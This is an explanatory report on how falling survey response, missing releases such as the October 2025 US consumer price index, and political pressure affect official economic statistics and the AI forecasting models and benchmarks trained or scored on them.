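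US corn acreage is the clearest recent case of a large error alongside low response. In June 2025 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) estimated that farmers had planted 95.2 million acres of corn. Southeast AgNet's *Farm Surveys Coming To Producers Mailboxes Soon* (2026) reports that the USDA raised the figure by more than 2 percent in August and raised it again in September. The final figure, in January 2026, was 98.8 million acres, 3.6 million above the first. Polansek (2026) of Reuters called the increases unprecedented, and grain prices, already low, fell by more than 5 percent.

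The error was about 3.8 percent of the June estimate. USDA's *Acreage* (2026), the following year's report, gives a 90 percent chance that the final corn figure will fall within 2.5 percent of the first one, based on 20 years of history. The 2025 error was well outside that range.

The response rate for the June 2025 survey was 43.6 percent. If missing answers had caused the whole error, farmers who didn't answer would have had to plant nearly 7 percent more corn than similar farmers who did. That is possible, but there are other explanations. Farmers answer the June survey before they finish planting, so some may have added corn afterwards. The estimate of acres harvested for grain was wrong partly because USDA expected the usual share of the crop to go to grain, while its survey of 73,000 farmers after the harvest found a much higher share, as AgWeb's *USDA Responds to Farmer Frustration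 After January Report Delivers Major Surprises* reports. USDA's statistics service had also lost much of its staff, and some experts told Polansek that this had hurt its accuracy.

The record-low 38 percent response to the March 2026 planting survey, two months after the final corn figure, suggests that error and nonresponse can reinforce each other. In E&E News' *USDA data shortcomings create 'circular problem' for farmers*, Seth Meyer, a former chief economist at USDA, described a "circular problem" in which farmers who lose confidence respond less, the reports can then be less accurate, and farmers lose more confidence.

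USDA enlarged its June 2026 sample of farmers by about 35 percent, as planned. The response rate fell to 39.8 percent, according to AgWeb's *USDA Acreage Report Shows More Corn Than Expected* (2026), but USDA still got about 23 percent more responses, which should cut the standard error by about a tenth. However, the share of farmers who didn't respond rose from 56 to 60 percent, so any bias from their absence grew by about 7 percent.

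The evidence from jobs, rents and corn suggests that low response doesn't always mean bad figures. National totals have mostly remained reliable, with the March 2025 jobs figure as the main exception. Figures for single industries, cities and crops are less reliable, and economists need these to find AI's effects.

### How errors get into a forecasting model

A model that learns from noisy figures finds weaker relationships than really exist. In a simple regression, if random noise in the input is unrelated to everything else,

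estimated effect = true effect × signal variance ÷ (signal variance + noise variance)

Suppose the noise variance is a quarter of the signal variance when 90 percent of people respond. The model's estimate will then be 1 ÷ 1.25 = 80 percent of the true effect. If response drops to 64 percent, the noise variance rises by 41 percent and the estimate falls to 74 percent of the true effect. A study that relates each industry's job losses to the Census Bureau's measure of its AI use would understate the connection because of this kind of noise.

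For forecasting, the weaker relationship is the right one to use as long as future data are equally noisy, because a model should give less weight to an unreliable figure. A model trained on cleaner data than it will receive gives new figures too much weight. A downloaded payroll history consists mostly of figures that BLS has revised, but the latest figure, on which the forecast depends most, is a first estimate. If the history were perfectly clean and the new figure had the noise in the 64 percent example, the model would react about 35 percent too strongly to each release. A 2003 paper by Koenig, Dolmas and Piger showed that the choice of vintage for estimating a forecasting equation can affect its accuracy. MACROCAST avoids the mismatch between training data and new data by training on each month's vintage.

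Revised payroll data also contain survey noise. The benchmark revision spreads its correction evenly over the year, so random ups and downs from the survey stay in the monthly history permanently. According to Decker, more than 70 percent of the private job growth that BLS first published for the year to March 2025 came from its model for new and closed firms. A system that learns to predict payrolls is therefore partly learning to predict that model's output.

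A constant bias does less damage because it affects past and future figures equally. But when response keeps falling, the bias keeps changing. In the unemployment example, suppose the true rate stayed at 4.36 percent and the gap between the two groups at one point. As response fell from 90 to 64 percent, the measured rate would drift down from 4.26 to 4.00 percent. A forecasting model could not distinguish this drift from a real improvement in the job market, and might extend it into the future.

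### A model that knows about revisions

A model might avoid some forecasting errors if its input showed how agencies had revised earlier figures. In *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, Taimoor Ahmed (2026) of Superior University in Lahore presents such a model, VINTAGE-TS. It leaves Amazon's Chronos-2 unchanged and adds a small model that adjusts its forecast. For each month, the system receives the latest value, the first archived value, the total revision so far, the time since publication and the number of changes.

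VINTAGE-TS makes two forecasts for the coming month: the figure the agency will publish first, and the figure that will be current 180 days later. It also estimates how closely the errors in the two forecasts move together, which it needs in order to say how large the revision is likely to be:

variance of the revision = variance of first figure + variance of later figure − 2 × covariance

Suppose forecasts of the first and revised estimates each have a standard error of 50,000 jobs. If their errors were uncorrelated, the forecast of the revision would have a standard error of about 71,000 jobs. If the correlation were 0.8, it would be about 32,000. A user who knew the correlation could separate uncertainty about the economy from uncertainty about how the agency will revise its estimate.

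Ahmed has not yet run the system on real economic data or with Chronos-2. He tested simpler versions on artificial monthly series, whose first values contained errors that faded over the following year. One method, a plain autoregression, used only the latest values. A second linear method also received the revision history. The third was a state-space model, which treats each published figure as the truth plus an error that shrinks with age. The table shows average errors over five sets of artificial data, with 48 forecasts of each kind per set:

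| Method | Error on the first figure | Error on the figure 180 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values only | 1.170 | 1.007 |
| Latest values and revision history | 1.411 | 1.231 |
| State-space model | 1.190 | 0.918 |

Adding the revision history made the linear method about 20 percent worse, probably because the method had to learn to use many extra inputs from few examples. An earlier run on a single dataset had shown a slight gain on the later figure, but that gain disappeared in the larger test. The state-space model did best on the later figure, but the artificial errors faded roughly as the model assumes, an advantage it might not have with real revisions.

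When Ahmed increased the revision errors eightfold, from a quarter of the standard size to twice the standard size, the plain method's error on the later figure rose by 47 percent and the state-space model's by 29 percent. If falling response makes revisions larger, a model that accounts for them sensibly could therefore lose less accuracy than one that ignores them.

Ahmed also tested what happens when a backtest uses revised data by mistake. In the single-dataset run, he gave the plain method later revisions that no forecaster would have had at the time. Its error on the later figure fell by about 10 percent, which could be chance, but its error on the first figure rose by about 20 percent. Early figures share some reporting errors, and the revisions had removed traces of those errors that helped to predict the next first release. So a backtest on revised data can make a model look better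 or worse, depending on which figure it is scored against.

Even a version that works on real data could learn only from errors that agencies later correct. It might help with payroll jobs, where the archive holds decades of revisions, but it would do little for the unemployment rate, because later figures never include the households that didn't answer.

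## What happened when official numbers went missing?

Falling response rates make a figure worse gradually, but twice in recent years a statistical agency has published no figure at all. The United States never issued a consumer price index for October 2025, and Britain stopped publishing its standard unemployment figures in October 2023. People and programs that needed those numbers had to use substitutes, and they used different ones.

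### The price index for October 2025

A US government shutdown stopped most work on the consumer price index from 1 October to 12 November 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had already collected September's prices, and it recalled some staff to publish the September index on 24 October, nine days late. No one surveyed October's prices. On 21 November BLS cancelled the October report and set the November one for 18 December, according to Bloomberg's *BLS Axes October CPI Report, Sets Dec. 18 for November Data* (2025). The Federal Reserve held its last meeting of the year before that date, so its latest official inflation rate was September's.

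*2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains why BLS decided not to collect the missing prices late. Its surveys record what shops charge now and don't rely on staff to remember last month's prices. The rent survey also covers different homes each month, so BLS would have had to survey two months' samples in about two weeks. BLS did obtain most of the data that come from other sources, such as private companies. Barclays estimated that those data make up 11 to 15 percent of the index.

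BLS still needed October values for its own calculations. Its software fills a missing price from similar items that BLS priced in the same month. It had no such prices for October, so the software used its last resort, carry-forward imputation, which repeats the last price collected. That was the September price for most goods and services and the April price for rents.

BLS knew that repeating old prices makes inflation look too low when most prices are rising, and projecting prices from their recent trend would probably have been more accurate. It decided against projecting them partly because an untested method, chosen at the last minute, could have looked like manipulation. That was a reasonable worry a few months after the president had dismissed the agency's commissioner. A new method would also have required new software and a period of public comment, which would have delayed the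 November index.

### Why the error lasted until April

The rent error lasted much longer than the shutdown because of how BLS measures rents. It divides its sample of rented homes into six panels and surveys each panel twice a year, six months apart. One panel's turns are April and October. Each month BLS calculates:

rent index this month = rent index last month × (panel's rents now ÷ same panel's rents six months ago)^(1/6)

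The sixth root turns a six-month change into an average monthly one. If rents rise 0.3 percent a month, the six-month ratio is 1.003⁶, or about 1.018, and its sixth root is 1.003. In October 2025 BLS used April's rents again, so the ratio was 1 and the index did not change.

From November to March the other five panels gave the correct monthly rise, but the index remained 0.3 percent too low. In April 2026 interviewers went back to the April and October panel, whose rents had last been collected a year earlier. The ratio of new to old rents was 1.003¹², and its sixth root is about 1.006, so the index rose by 0.6 percent in April. This was twice the true rate and returned the index to the right level.

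| Month | True rent index | Published rent index | Published monthly rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.3% |
| October 2025 | 100.30 | 100.00 | 0 |
| November 2025 | 100.60 | 100.30 | 0.3% |
| March 2026 | 101.81 | 101.51 | 0.3% |
| April 2026 | 102.12 | 102.12 | 0.6% |

The real index followed this pattern. Rents rose by 0.16 percent in March 2026 and by 0.49 percent in April. A forecasting program without information about the panels would have wrongly treated the larger April increase as a sudden jump in rents.

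BLS economists later tested other ways of filling in the missing October data. The table shows the October rise each method produces for rent and for owners' equivalent rent, which estimates what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes.

| Method for October 2025 | Rent | Owners' equivalent rent |
|---|---|---|
| Carry-forward (the method BLS used) | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat November's change | 0.24% | 0.34% |
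| Average September's and November's changes | 0.26% | 0.27% |
| Use the panel's average change since April 2021 | 0.44% | 0.42% |
| Simulate each home from its own history | 0.49–0.53% | 0.47–0.59% |

By April 2026 all the methods gave almost exactly the same index as the published one, so the missing data distorted the level only temporarily. Their estimates for October differ by a factor of about two, and the lower ones are more believable. April's 0.49 percent rise covers a full year of changes in that panel, which is normally split between the October and April figures. If October's share had been 0.53 percent, the panel's rents would have had to fall slightly over the following six months.

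Rent and owners' equivalent rent make up about a third of the price index. Carry-forward therefore lowered the annual inflation rate from October to March by about 0.1 percentage points on the lower estimates, and by nearly 0.2 on the highest.

### The surprise in November

On 18 December BLS reported that prices had risen 2.7 percent in the year to November and 0.2 percent since September. Two days earlier, Harrison and Cooper (2025), in *U.S. CPI Preview*, had collected analysts' forecasts, with a median of 3.05 percent for the year and a rise of about 0.5 percent since September. The rent error can explain only part of the difference, because annual inflation would have been about 2.8 or 2.9 percent without it.

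The timing of the survey may have contributed. Price collection began on 14 November, so most of it took place in the second half of the month, when shops were offering Black Friday discounts. Goldman Sachs had expected this to lower inflation by only 0.04 percentage points. In some cities, BLS prices many items only every second month. For items priced in even-numbered months, it carried August's prices forward to October, so the national index missed about two months of price changes for those items in those cities until December. Even with extra collection hours, BLS did not get enough data to publish a car insurance index for November.

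The forecasters may also have been wrong about inflation. Harrison and Cooper quote the investment bank Jefferies, which could forecast October as usual from private data and futures prices but had no official October figure to build on for November. It called its November forecast "a forecast based on a forecast".

### What programs and agencies put in the gap

Programs that request the October 2025 index from BLS's data interface get a dash and a footnote about the shutdown. A program that expects a number may crash, which alerts its owner. A program that drops the row without warning can give wrong answers for a year. Programs often calculate annual inflation by comparing the latest value with the one twelve rows earlier. Without the October 2025 row, that comparison covers thirteen months instead of twelve when the latest value is from November 2025 through October 2026. At a steady 3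 percent inflation, the program would report 3.25 percent.

Users who noticed the gap filled it in several ways:

| User | What it used for October 2025 | Implied price rise in October |
|---|---|---|
| BLS price index | Last price collected | 0 for surveyed items |
| BLS productivity figures | Average of September and November | about 0.1% |
| Cleveland Fed | Its own model's estimate | about 0.2% |
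| US Treasury | Average monthly rise over the previous year | 0.25% |

The Treasury's rate is not seasonally adjusted, so it isn't strictly comparable with the two above it.

**The Treasury** needed a number because the government pays holders of its inflation-linked bonds according to the index. October's index determines the bonds' value in December. Traders in a $7 trillion market had begun studying fallback clauses that lawyers wrote decades ago and no one had tested, according to Bloomberg's *Traders in $7 Trillion Market Turn to Obscure Option to CPI Data* (2025). The Treasury's clause extends the latest annual trend by a month:

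October index = September 2025 index × (September 2025 index ÷ September 2024 index)^(1/12)

Prices had risen 3.01 percent over the previous 12 months, or about 0.25 percent a month, which gave a price index of 325.604 for October. Under the Treasury's rules, that number stays in force for payments on inflation-protected bonds even if a better one appears, as TipsWatch's *Synthetic calculation results in 0.25% inflation for October* (2025) explains. The number may be slightly wrong, but investors could work it out in advance and no official had to choose it.

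The Cleveland Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, runs a model that nowcasts inflation and needs recent monthly rates as input. *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach to Missing October and November 2025 CPI* (2025) describes how the bank used the model's own estimate for October's missing rate. It then calculated November's rise as the remaining increase needed to reach the official November index.

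On 16 December the model estimated that prices rose 0.18 percent in October and 0.32 percent in November, or 0.50 percent together. The official rise over the two months was 0.2 percent. Fixing October at about 0.18 percent puts all of the model's error into November and leaves that month's rise close to zero, although the error could just as well have been in October. The bank labels both rates as model-dependent and unofficial. If someone copied them into a training set without that label, a new model would be trained on an older model's estimates as if they were official data.

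BLS itself used more than one method to handle the missing October prices. Its seasonal adjustment normally requires 60 consecutive months of data, so applying that rule strictly could have left it unable to publish seasonally adjusted prices for about five years. BLS instead filled in October with the geometric mean of September and November. For the 2025 annual average, it used only the other 11 months. If prices rise steadily at 3 percent a year, omitting October makes the average about 0.08 percent too low, because October's prices would have been above the average for the year.

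The shutdown also stopped the household survey, and BLS cancelled the October employment report, according to Reuters' *US cancels release of CPI report for October because of government shutdown* (2025). BLS uses that survey to estimate the hours of the self-employed and the unpaid overtime of salaried staff, which are part of the total hours used to calculate output per hour. BLS's *Productivity program treatment of missing October 2025 source data* explains that it filled in October with a weighted average of the neighbouring months and marked the month as missing in its seasonal models, so that the estimate could not influence them. The estimate should have little effect on measured productivity, since it covers one month of the quarter and a minor part of all hours worked. The productivity programme uses the consumer price index only to adjust pay for inflation. But the Bureau of Economic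 Analysis also uses consumer prices to adjust much of consumer spending when it calculates real output, so the missing index can affect output per hour too.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also lost two months of its consumer spending survey, because the Census Bureau did not interview households in October or November 2025 and restarted only on 5 December. The survey determines how much weight each product gets in the price index, which the gap has not yet affected. If BLS filled the gap using the other ten months, it would miss the start of Christmas shopping. It held two public meetings with outside experts in May 2026 to discuss what to do.

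### Bets on a report that never came

Prediction markets use official releases to decide who gets paid, and some had sold contracts on October's inflation. On Polymarket, traders buy shares that pay a dollar if an event happens. Its October contracts named the BLS report due on 13 November 2025 and did not specify what would happen if there was no report.

Polymarket appears to have paid out on September's figures instead, which were 3.0 percent for annual inflation and 0.3 percent for monthly inflation. Struct's trade record, *Will annual inflation increase by 3.0% in October?*, ends with "Yes" shares selling at 99.9 cents. Orrery's *The market moved* puts the contract on a 0.3 percent monthly rise at 100 cents, and Orrery's *Will monthly inflation increase by 0.5% or more in October?* lists that contract as settled at "No". Only about $282,000 was traded on the five annual contracts, according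 to Accrue's *October Inflation*.

These payouts did not depend on October's prices. By the Treasury's number, annual inflation in October was 3.1 percent, so the 3.0 percent contract should have lost. A forecaster who predicted October's rate correctly would have done worse than one who looked up September's. Anyone who trained or scored an AI system on these outcomes would be using a false inflation rate for October.

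According to Struct's *Will monthly inflation increase by 0.5% or more in November?*, Polymarket's November contract settles on the latest month with data if BLS has not released the November figure by the next scheduled report. That makes the result predictable, but it pays people based on a month they weren't betting on.

Kalshi, the US exchange, had prepared for shutdowns by extending its contracts until the data came out or until six months after the shutdown ended, whichever was sooner. Kalshi (2023) told its regulator that all contracts would otherwise settle at "No" if the data did not appear in time. ClearMarket, which copies Kalshi's terms, shows the same clause in the contract for November 2026.

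An extension works for a late report but not for a cancelled one. By 12 May 2026, six months after the shutdown ended, there was still no October index. Under a rule Kalshi added in 2024 for missing data, the exchange decides on a fair split between the two sides. It could base the split on the market price. Before the cancellation, traders gave a 44 percent chance that prices had risen by more than 0.2 percent in October, according to Barchart's *Markets bet on whether CPI will rise more than 0.2% in October*. On that basis, a "Yes" holder would get 44 cents and a "No" holder 56, whichever was right, and September's inflation would not affect the payout.

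Tests of AI forecasting have the same problem. ForecastBench settles its dataset questions with the latest available value. If a question asked whether the price index would be higher in October than in September, that rule, applied literally, would compare September's index with itself and settle the question as no. A sensible forecaster who gave a 95 percent chance of a rise would get a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible. No later release would correct the score, because October's index will never exist. Dropping such questions would be fairer, since their outcome depends on the missing data and not on prices.

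### Britain's unemployment figures

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) measures unemployment with its Labour Force Survey, the counterpart of the US Current Population Survey. The survey's response rate kept falling after the pandemic, to below 20 percent. Johnson reports that the ONS suspended the standard figures from October 2023 to January 2024. Unlike BLS, the ONS had survey responses for those months, but it no longer trusted them because the people who responded seemed to differ from those who did not.

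If unemployment were one percentage point higher among people who don't answer the survey than among those who do, the estimate would be 0.8 points too low at a 20 percent response rate and 0.36 points too low at the lowest US response rate.

While the survey was suspended, the ONS published experimental estimates based on administrative data. It took the last survey figures it was willing to use and updated them in line with changes in payroll tax records and unemployment benefit claims. For example, if the last unemployment rate was 4.0 percent and the share of people claiming benefits then rose by a twentieth, the new estimate would be 4.2 percent.

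Benefit claims can help estimate unemployment as long as the two move together. But some people who are looking for work can't claim benefits, and some claimants have low-paid jobs. Payroll records leave out the self-employed and don't show why someone who has left a job isn't working.

That last gap matters to the Bank of England, which sets interest rates partly according to how hard it is for employers to find workers. If 100,000 people lose their jobs and look for new ones, employers have more applicants and pay tends to rise more slowly. If the same number stop working because they are ill or have retired, employers get no extra applicants. Payroll records show the same fall in both cases, and only a household survey can tell them apart. The Bank had to rely more on other evidence, such as surveys of businesses. In November 2024, months after the official figures had returned, its governor,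 Andrew Bailey, still publicly described the poor data as a substantial problem.

The ONS brought the old survey back in early 2024 with new weights, and it recruited more interviewers to raise the response rate. It has also been developing a replacement, the Transformed Labour Force Survey, which people mostly fill in online. The ONS originally planned to switch in 2024 but postponed it more than once. In 2025 it did not expect to switch before late 2026.

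The British gap is now harder for a program to detect than the American one. When the ONS reintroduced the survey, it also published figures for the suspended months, so the current series has no dash or blank in late 2023. A backtest that downloads that series and simulates a forecast from December 2023 would use unemployment rates that no one had at the time.

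## How can official figures be manipulated, and what protects them?

Governments have deliberately manipulated their own figures, whereas the gaps in the American and British figures came from a shutdown and falling response rates. Officials can alter a number before it is published, change the method so that the same facts give a more welcome result, or stop publishing a series that shows unwelcome results. They can also replace or threaten the staff, which makes the other methods easier.

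### Argentina's altered price index

In early 2007 Argentina's commerce secretary, Guillermo Moreno, wanted lower inflation figures from the statistical office, INDEC. He asked which shops its price collectors visited, information that is secret by law. Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician in charge of the index, refused to tell him, and the government removed her. INDEC published an inflation figure of 1.1 percent for that January, and she later said her team had measured about 2 percent.

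The economist Alberto Cavallo checked Argentina's official inflation figures against online prices. From October 2007 to March 2011, his software recorded prices every day from the website of a large supermarket in Argentina, and did the same in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. In the other four countries, the online index stayed close to official inflation. In Argentina, it rose by more than 20 percent a year, against about 8 percent in the official index. Over three and a half years, prices would rise by 89 percent at the online rate and 31 percent at the official rate.

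The comparison with the four other countries makes this evidence strong. If online prices rose faster than prices in shops, the same gap would have appeared in Brazil or Chile. Cavallo's index used prices from one supermarket, so it left out rents and bus fares and could not give the exact inflation rate. But a gap of 12 points a year is far too large for those omissions to explain.

The lower index saved Argentina's government money by reducing payments on its inflation-linked bonds. In 2011 the government fined private economists who published their own estimates, and opposition members of Congress began announcing the average of those estimates instead. In 2013 Argentina became the first country the International Monetary Fund had censured over its data. After a change of government, INDEC started a new index in 2016 and warned users to treat its figures from January 2007 to December 2015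 with reservations. A program that downloads the numbers without the notes won't retrieve that warning.

### Greece and the statistician who corrected the deficit

In the spring of 2009 Greece told Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, that it expected a government deficit of 3.7 percent of GDP that year. By October a new government had raised the figure to 12.5 percent. In January 2010 the European Commission reported that Greek authorities had deliberately misreported data, and that the accounts left out items such as hospitals' unpaid bills.

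Greece then set up a new statistical office, ELSTAT, run by Andreas Georgiou, who had spent two decades at the International Monetary Fund. In November 2010 he put the 2009 deficit at 15.4 percent. Eurostat accepted the figure and continued to accept ELSTAT's data in later years.

Greek prosecutors nevertheless charged Georgiou with inflating the deficit, an accusation that suited politicians who blamed his figures for the country's austerity. Courts dismissed the charge several times, but prosecutors kept reviving it until the case ended in 2019. In 2017 a court convicted him of the lesser offence of sending the deficit figure to Eurostat without a vote of ELSTAT's board, and gave him a two-year suspended sentence. European standards make the head of a statistical office solely responsible for such decisions, so a board vote on the size of the deficit would have been improper. The European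 Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Greece had denied him a fair hearing.

The false figures came to light partly because Eurostat could send inspectors and refuse to endorse a member country's numbers. No outside body has that power over US statistics. The prosecution also shows that pressure on staff can do harm even after the figures have been corrected, because the next head of the office knows that the last one was prosecuted.

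### The series China stopped publishing

In June 2023 China's unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24 reached 21.3 percent, a record. In August the National Bureau of Statistics stopped publishing the rate and said the method needed improvement. In January 2024 the bureau published a new version that left out students looking for work and put the rate for December 2023 at 14.9 percent.

The new definition is defensible, because a student who wants an evening job is in a different position from a graduate with no income. But the international standard counts both as unemployed. The bureau did not publish figures for any month under both definitions, so nobody outside it can tell how much of the 6.4-point drop came from the change in definition. The Census Bureau created the same problem when it reworded its AI question.

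China has dropped many other series with less explanation. In May 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had stopped publishing hundreds of them, including figures on land sales and cremations.

Local officials in China have also altered numbers outright, because their promotions depended on growth. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning province admitted that its cities and counties had inflated their revenue figures from 2011 to 2014. The economists Chen, Chen, Hsieh and Song checked reported output against value-added tax receipts, which are costly to fake because someone has to pay the tax. They estimated that official figures overstated national growth by nearly two percentage points a year from 2010 to 2016.

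### Checking growth against lights at night

Places usually look brighter in satellite images taken at night as their economies grow. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the economist Luis Martínez used this to test whether authoritarian governments exaggerate growth. He compared reported GDP with night-time light in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013.

Suppose *A* measures how authoritarian a country is, from 0 for the freest to 1 for the least free, and σ is the exaggeration at the authoritarian end:

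reported growth = (1 + σ × A) × true growth

True growth cannot be observed, but light can. If true growth equals β times the growth in light, plus other influences, then

reported growth = β × light growth + (β × σ) × A × light growth + other influences

A regression of reported growth on light growth and on light growth multiplied by *A* estimates β and β × σ. Dividing the second by the first gives σ. For example, if 10 percent more light goes with 2.0 percent more reported GDP in the freest countries and 2.7 percent more in the least free, then σ = 0.7 ÷ 2.0 = 0.35.

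Martínez's estimate was about 35 percent. At that rate, a dictatorship that reports growth of 6.75 percent has really grown by 5 percent.

The method assumes that a given increase in light means the same real growth everywhere, apart from differences the model controls for. But an economy that grows through oil exports may add a lot of output and little light. Martínez controlled for many such differences between countries, and the result remained. He also found the pattern only in the parts of GDP that depend on the government's own information and that outsiders can't easily check. Ordinary differences in how countries light their streets would not easily explain that.

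The satellite data are also limited, because older sensors could not register further brightening in city centres that already gave the maximum reading, and readings changed from one satellite to the next. More importantly, the 35 percent is an average over thousands of country-years, so it can't show that one government faked one year's figure. Night lights could not be used to detect 50,000 invented jobs in a US monthly report.

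### The dismissal of the BLS commissioner

On 1 August 2025 BLS published a weak jobs figure for July and revised its figures for May and June down by a total of 258,000. President Trump had the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, dismissed the same day, partway through her four-year term. The law allows a president to remove a commissioner early.

*The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces his posts, which accused her of faking job numbers before the 2024 election to help Kamala Harris. As evidence, he cited two overstatements of job growth, of about 818,000 and 112,000, and he called the new figures "RIGGED" against Republicans. The White House also published an article on what it called the agency's long record of inaccuracy and incompetence.

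The revisions were real and unusually large, and falling survey response rates are a fair reason to demand better surveys. The accusation of fraud has much less support. BLS announced the 818,000-job correction on 21 August 2024, eleven weeks before the election, which an agency trying to help the party in power would be unlikely to do. Decker's work shows that late survey responses explain most of the 2025 revisions. The commissioner also has no role in calculating the numbers.

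An addendum to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at a Crossroads* (2025) made that last point and warned that the unsupported claims would themselves undermine trust.

Bloom and his three co-authors tried to estimate that loss in dollars. They measured how far an index of uncertainty about economic policy rose after the dismissal, and used earlier research to translate the rise into lost output. They concluded that trust in the figures is worth about $25 for every $1 of the BLS budget. The estimate is rough, because new tariffs and the weak jobs report itself arrived within a day of the dismissal and could also have raised uncertainty. One of the co-authors, Erica Groshen, is a former BLS commissioner.

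Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of BLS, as commissioner, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. He then picked Brett Matsumoto, an inflation specialist who had worked at BLS since 2015 and was on loan to the White House Council of Economic Advisers. The Senate confirmed Matsumoto by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026 (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). Hours before the vote, BLS had published its largest downward revisions since those that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal.

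Groshen welcomed Matsumoto as an insider with no history of political writing. Matsumoto told senators that career staff would approve any change to data or methods, and that BLS would announce it in advance with the supporting research. The promise is sensible, but it depends on him, and his predecessor's dismissal shows how quickly a commissioner can be removed.

### The plan to move BLS to the Commerce Department

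The administration wants to put the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis together in the Department of Commerce. The BLS *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* lists the aims as better use of shared data, lower costs, higher quality and less work for survey respondents. It projects savings of $21.1 million from the merger and from leaving vacated posts unfilled.

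*Proposed Federal Budget Signals Cuts to Core Economic Data Capacity* (2025), from C2ER, an association of economic researchers, traces the idea of merging the agencies to the Obama years. Some groups of data users also favour a merger. David Johnson pointed out that the agencies struggle to share data, and one department could fix that.

The proposed move is dangerous because it would give one cabinet secretary authority over the figures on jobs, prices, output and population. At present, the Census Bureau interviews households for the unemployment rate and BLS calculates it, so anyone who wanted to pressure both agencies would have to work through two departments. The administration also proposed the move for fiscal 2026, and Congress has not carried it out.

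### The order on privacy methods

Statistical agencies must publish figures without revealing anyone's answers. Suppose a county has two data-centre companies, one with 300 workers and one with 40. If the Census Bureau publishes the total of 340, the larger company can subtract its own 300 and learn that its rival has 40.

The bureau can keep companies from working out each other's size in three ways. Suppression leaves the cell blank, but the bureau must then blank out other cells too, or readers could work out the missing number from the totals. Coarsening gives less detail, such as "250 to 499" or only the state total. Noise infusion changes the numbers slightly at random. The bureau might publish 327 instead of the true figure, for example, so that neither company could be sure of the other's size. Across a whole state, the random errors largely cancel out.

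On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned noise infusion at the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It made coarsening the preferred method and suppression a last resort.

The administration defends its policy on grounds of accuracy and trust. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that deliberate errors had raised concerns about the statistics, especially after the 2020 census. According to the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026), officials have also argued that the advanced techniques are hard to explain to the public. These complaints have some basis. Alabama sued over the census method in 2021, and small towns had reason to dislike population counts the bureau had deliberately altered.

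The Commerce Department's order on disclosure avoidance leads to less detailed statistics or weaker privacy. Barry Johnson and Bowen argue in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that it pushes protection back towards the standards of the 1980 census, which the Census Bureau has shown modern computers can defeat. The order also counts swapping records between similar households as noise, according to the Data Foundation's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*. The Association of Public Data Users reported an indefinite delay to the American Community Survey, the bureau's large annual household survey, in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026).

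Most monthly economic indicators already rely on suppression, so the order barely affects them. It matters more for the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which count hires and departures by industry, place and workers' age. The Economic Innovation Group's *A New Threat to Economic Data* explains that noise infusion makes it possible to publish this detail. Few official sources are better suited to showing whether firms in one industry have stopped hiring young people. For now, the bureau will keep using noise in these indicators where its agreements with the states that supply the records require it.

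The order matters for independence because of who made the decision. A 2024 federal rule, the Trust Regulation, makes each statistical agency responsible for judging whether its own protections for confidential data are adequate, and Pierson and colleagues conclude that the order seems to undermine that authority directly. Nothing suggests that the order biases any figure in the administration's favour.

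### The order on at-will employment

On 3 June 2026 Trump moved nearly 8,000 career posts into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, which makes their holders much easier to dismiss. In *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, the White House argues that an elected president needs officials who carry out his policies. It adds that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors think they could remove someone for serious misconduct. It promises to fill the posts on merit, without regard to party.

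Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will* (2026) reports that the list is much shorter than the 50,000 posts the government first estimated. Pierson and colleagues found that it covers some statisticians in the White House budget office and the chief of staff of the Agriculture Department's Economic Research Service. It includes no one else at the statistical agencies, although it may cover lawyers and personnel staff in their parent departments.

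Staff who compile the jobs figure therefore keep their protection for now. Groshen worries that a later list could include them, although they produce numbers that affect policy and don't make policy. According to Defense One (2026), whistleblower reports from people in the new category now go to their own agency's general counsel instead of the independent Office of Special Counsel. A statistician in that category who saw a superior change a figure would have to report it to a lawyer working for the same department.

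### What makes quiet falsification hard

US rules on official statistics come mainly from directives of the White House budget office. Statistical Policy Directive No. 1 requires agencies to produce relevant, accurate and objective figures and to protect the people who supply the data. Directive No. 3 covers the principal economic indicators and limits who sees them before their fixed release dates. The president's economic advisers normally see the figures only shortly beforehand, and other officials may not comment until the public has them. A 2018 law wrote the duties of Directive No. 1 into statute, and the Trust Regulation spells them out, including the requirement that figures be free from undue influence and the appearance of it.

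These rules leave little time for tampering, and the way the figures are produced also makes it harder. Many people handle each figure, and the jobs total has to agree with hundreds of industry series, so anyone who falsified the total would have to falsify some of those series too.

The tax records are the strongest check because state governments collect them. If someone added 50,000 invented jobs every month for a year, the total would be 600,000 too high by March, or about 0.4 percent, and the benchmark revision would remove the excess. But the survey's unintentional error for March 2025 was larger, at 862,000, so the tax count would correct the figures without showing that anyone had cheated. The correction could also arrive more than a year after the first false report.

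BLS and the Census Bureau publish the anonymous individual answers behind the unemployment rate, so anyone can repeat the calculation. This confirms the arithmetic, but not that the answers are genuine. Each adult in the sample represents roughly 3,600 people, so lowering the rate by 0.3 points, which means reclassifying about 500,000 people, would take only about 140 altered records. No tax count would contradict the change, but it would be risky to make because most of those people would be in the sample again the next month and interviewers would know what they had recorded.

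| Route | What would expose it in the United States | What could get past |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the number | Tax records, private price data, staff who speak out | A change smaller than the usual error |
| Changing the method | Advance notice and published research | A defensible change that someone chose for its result |
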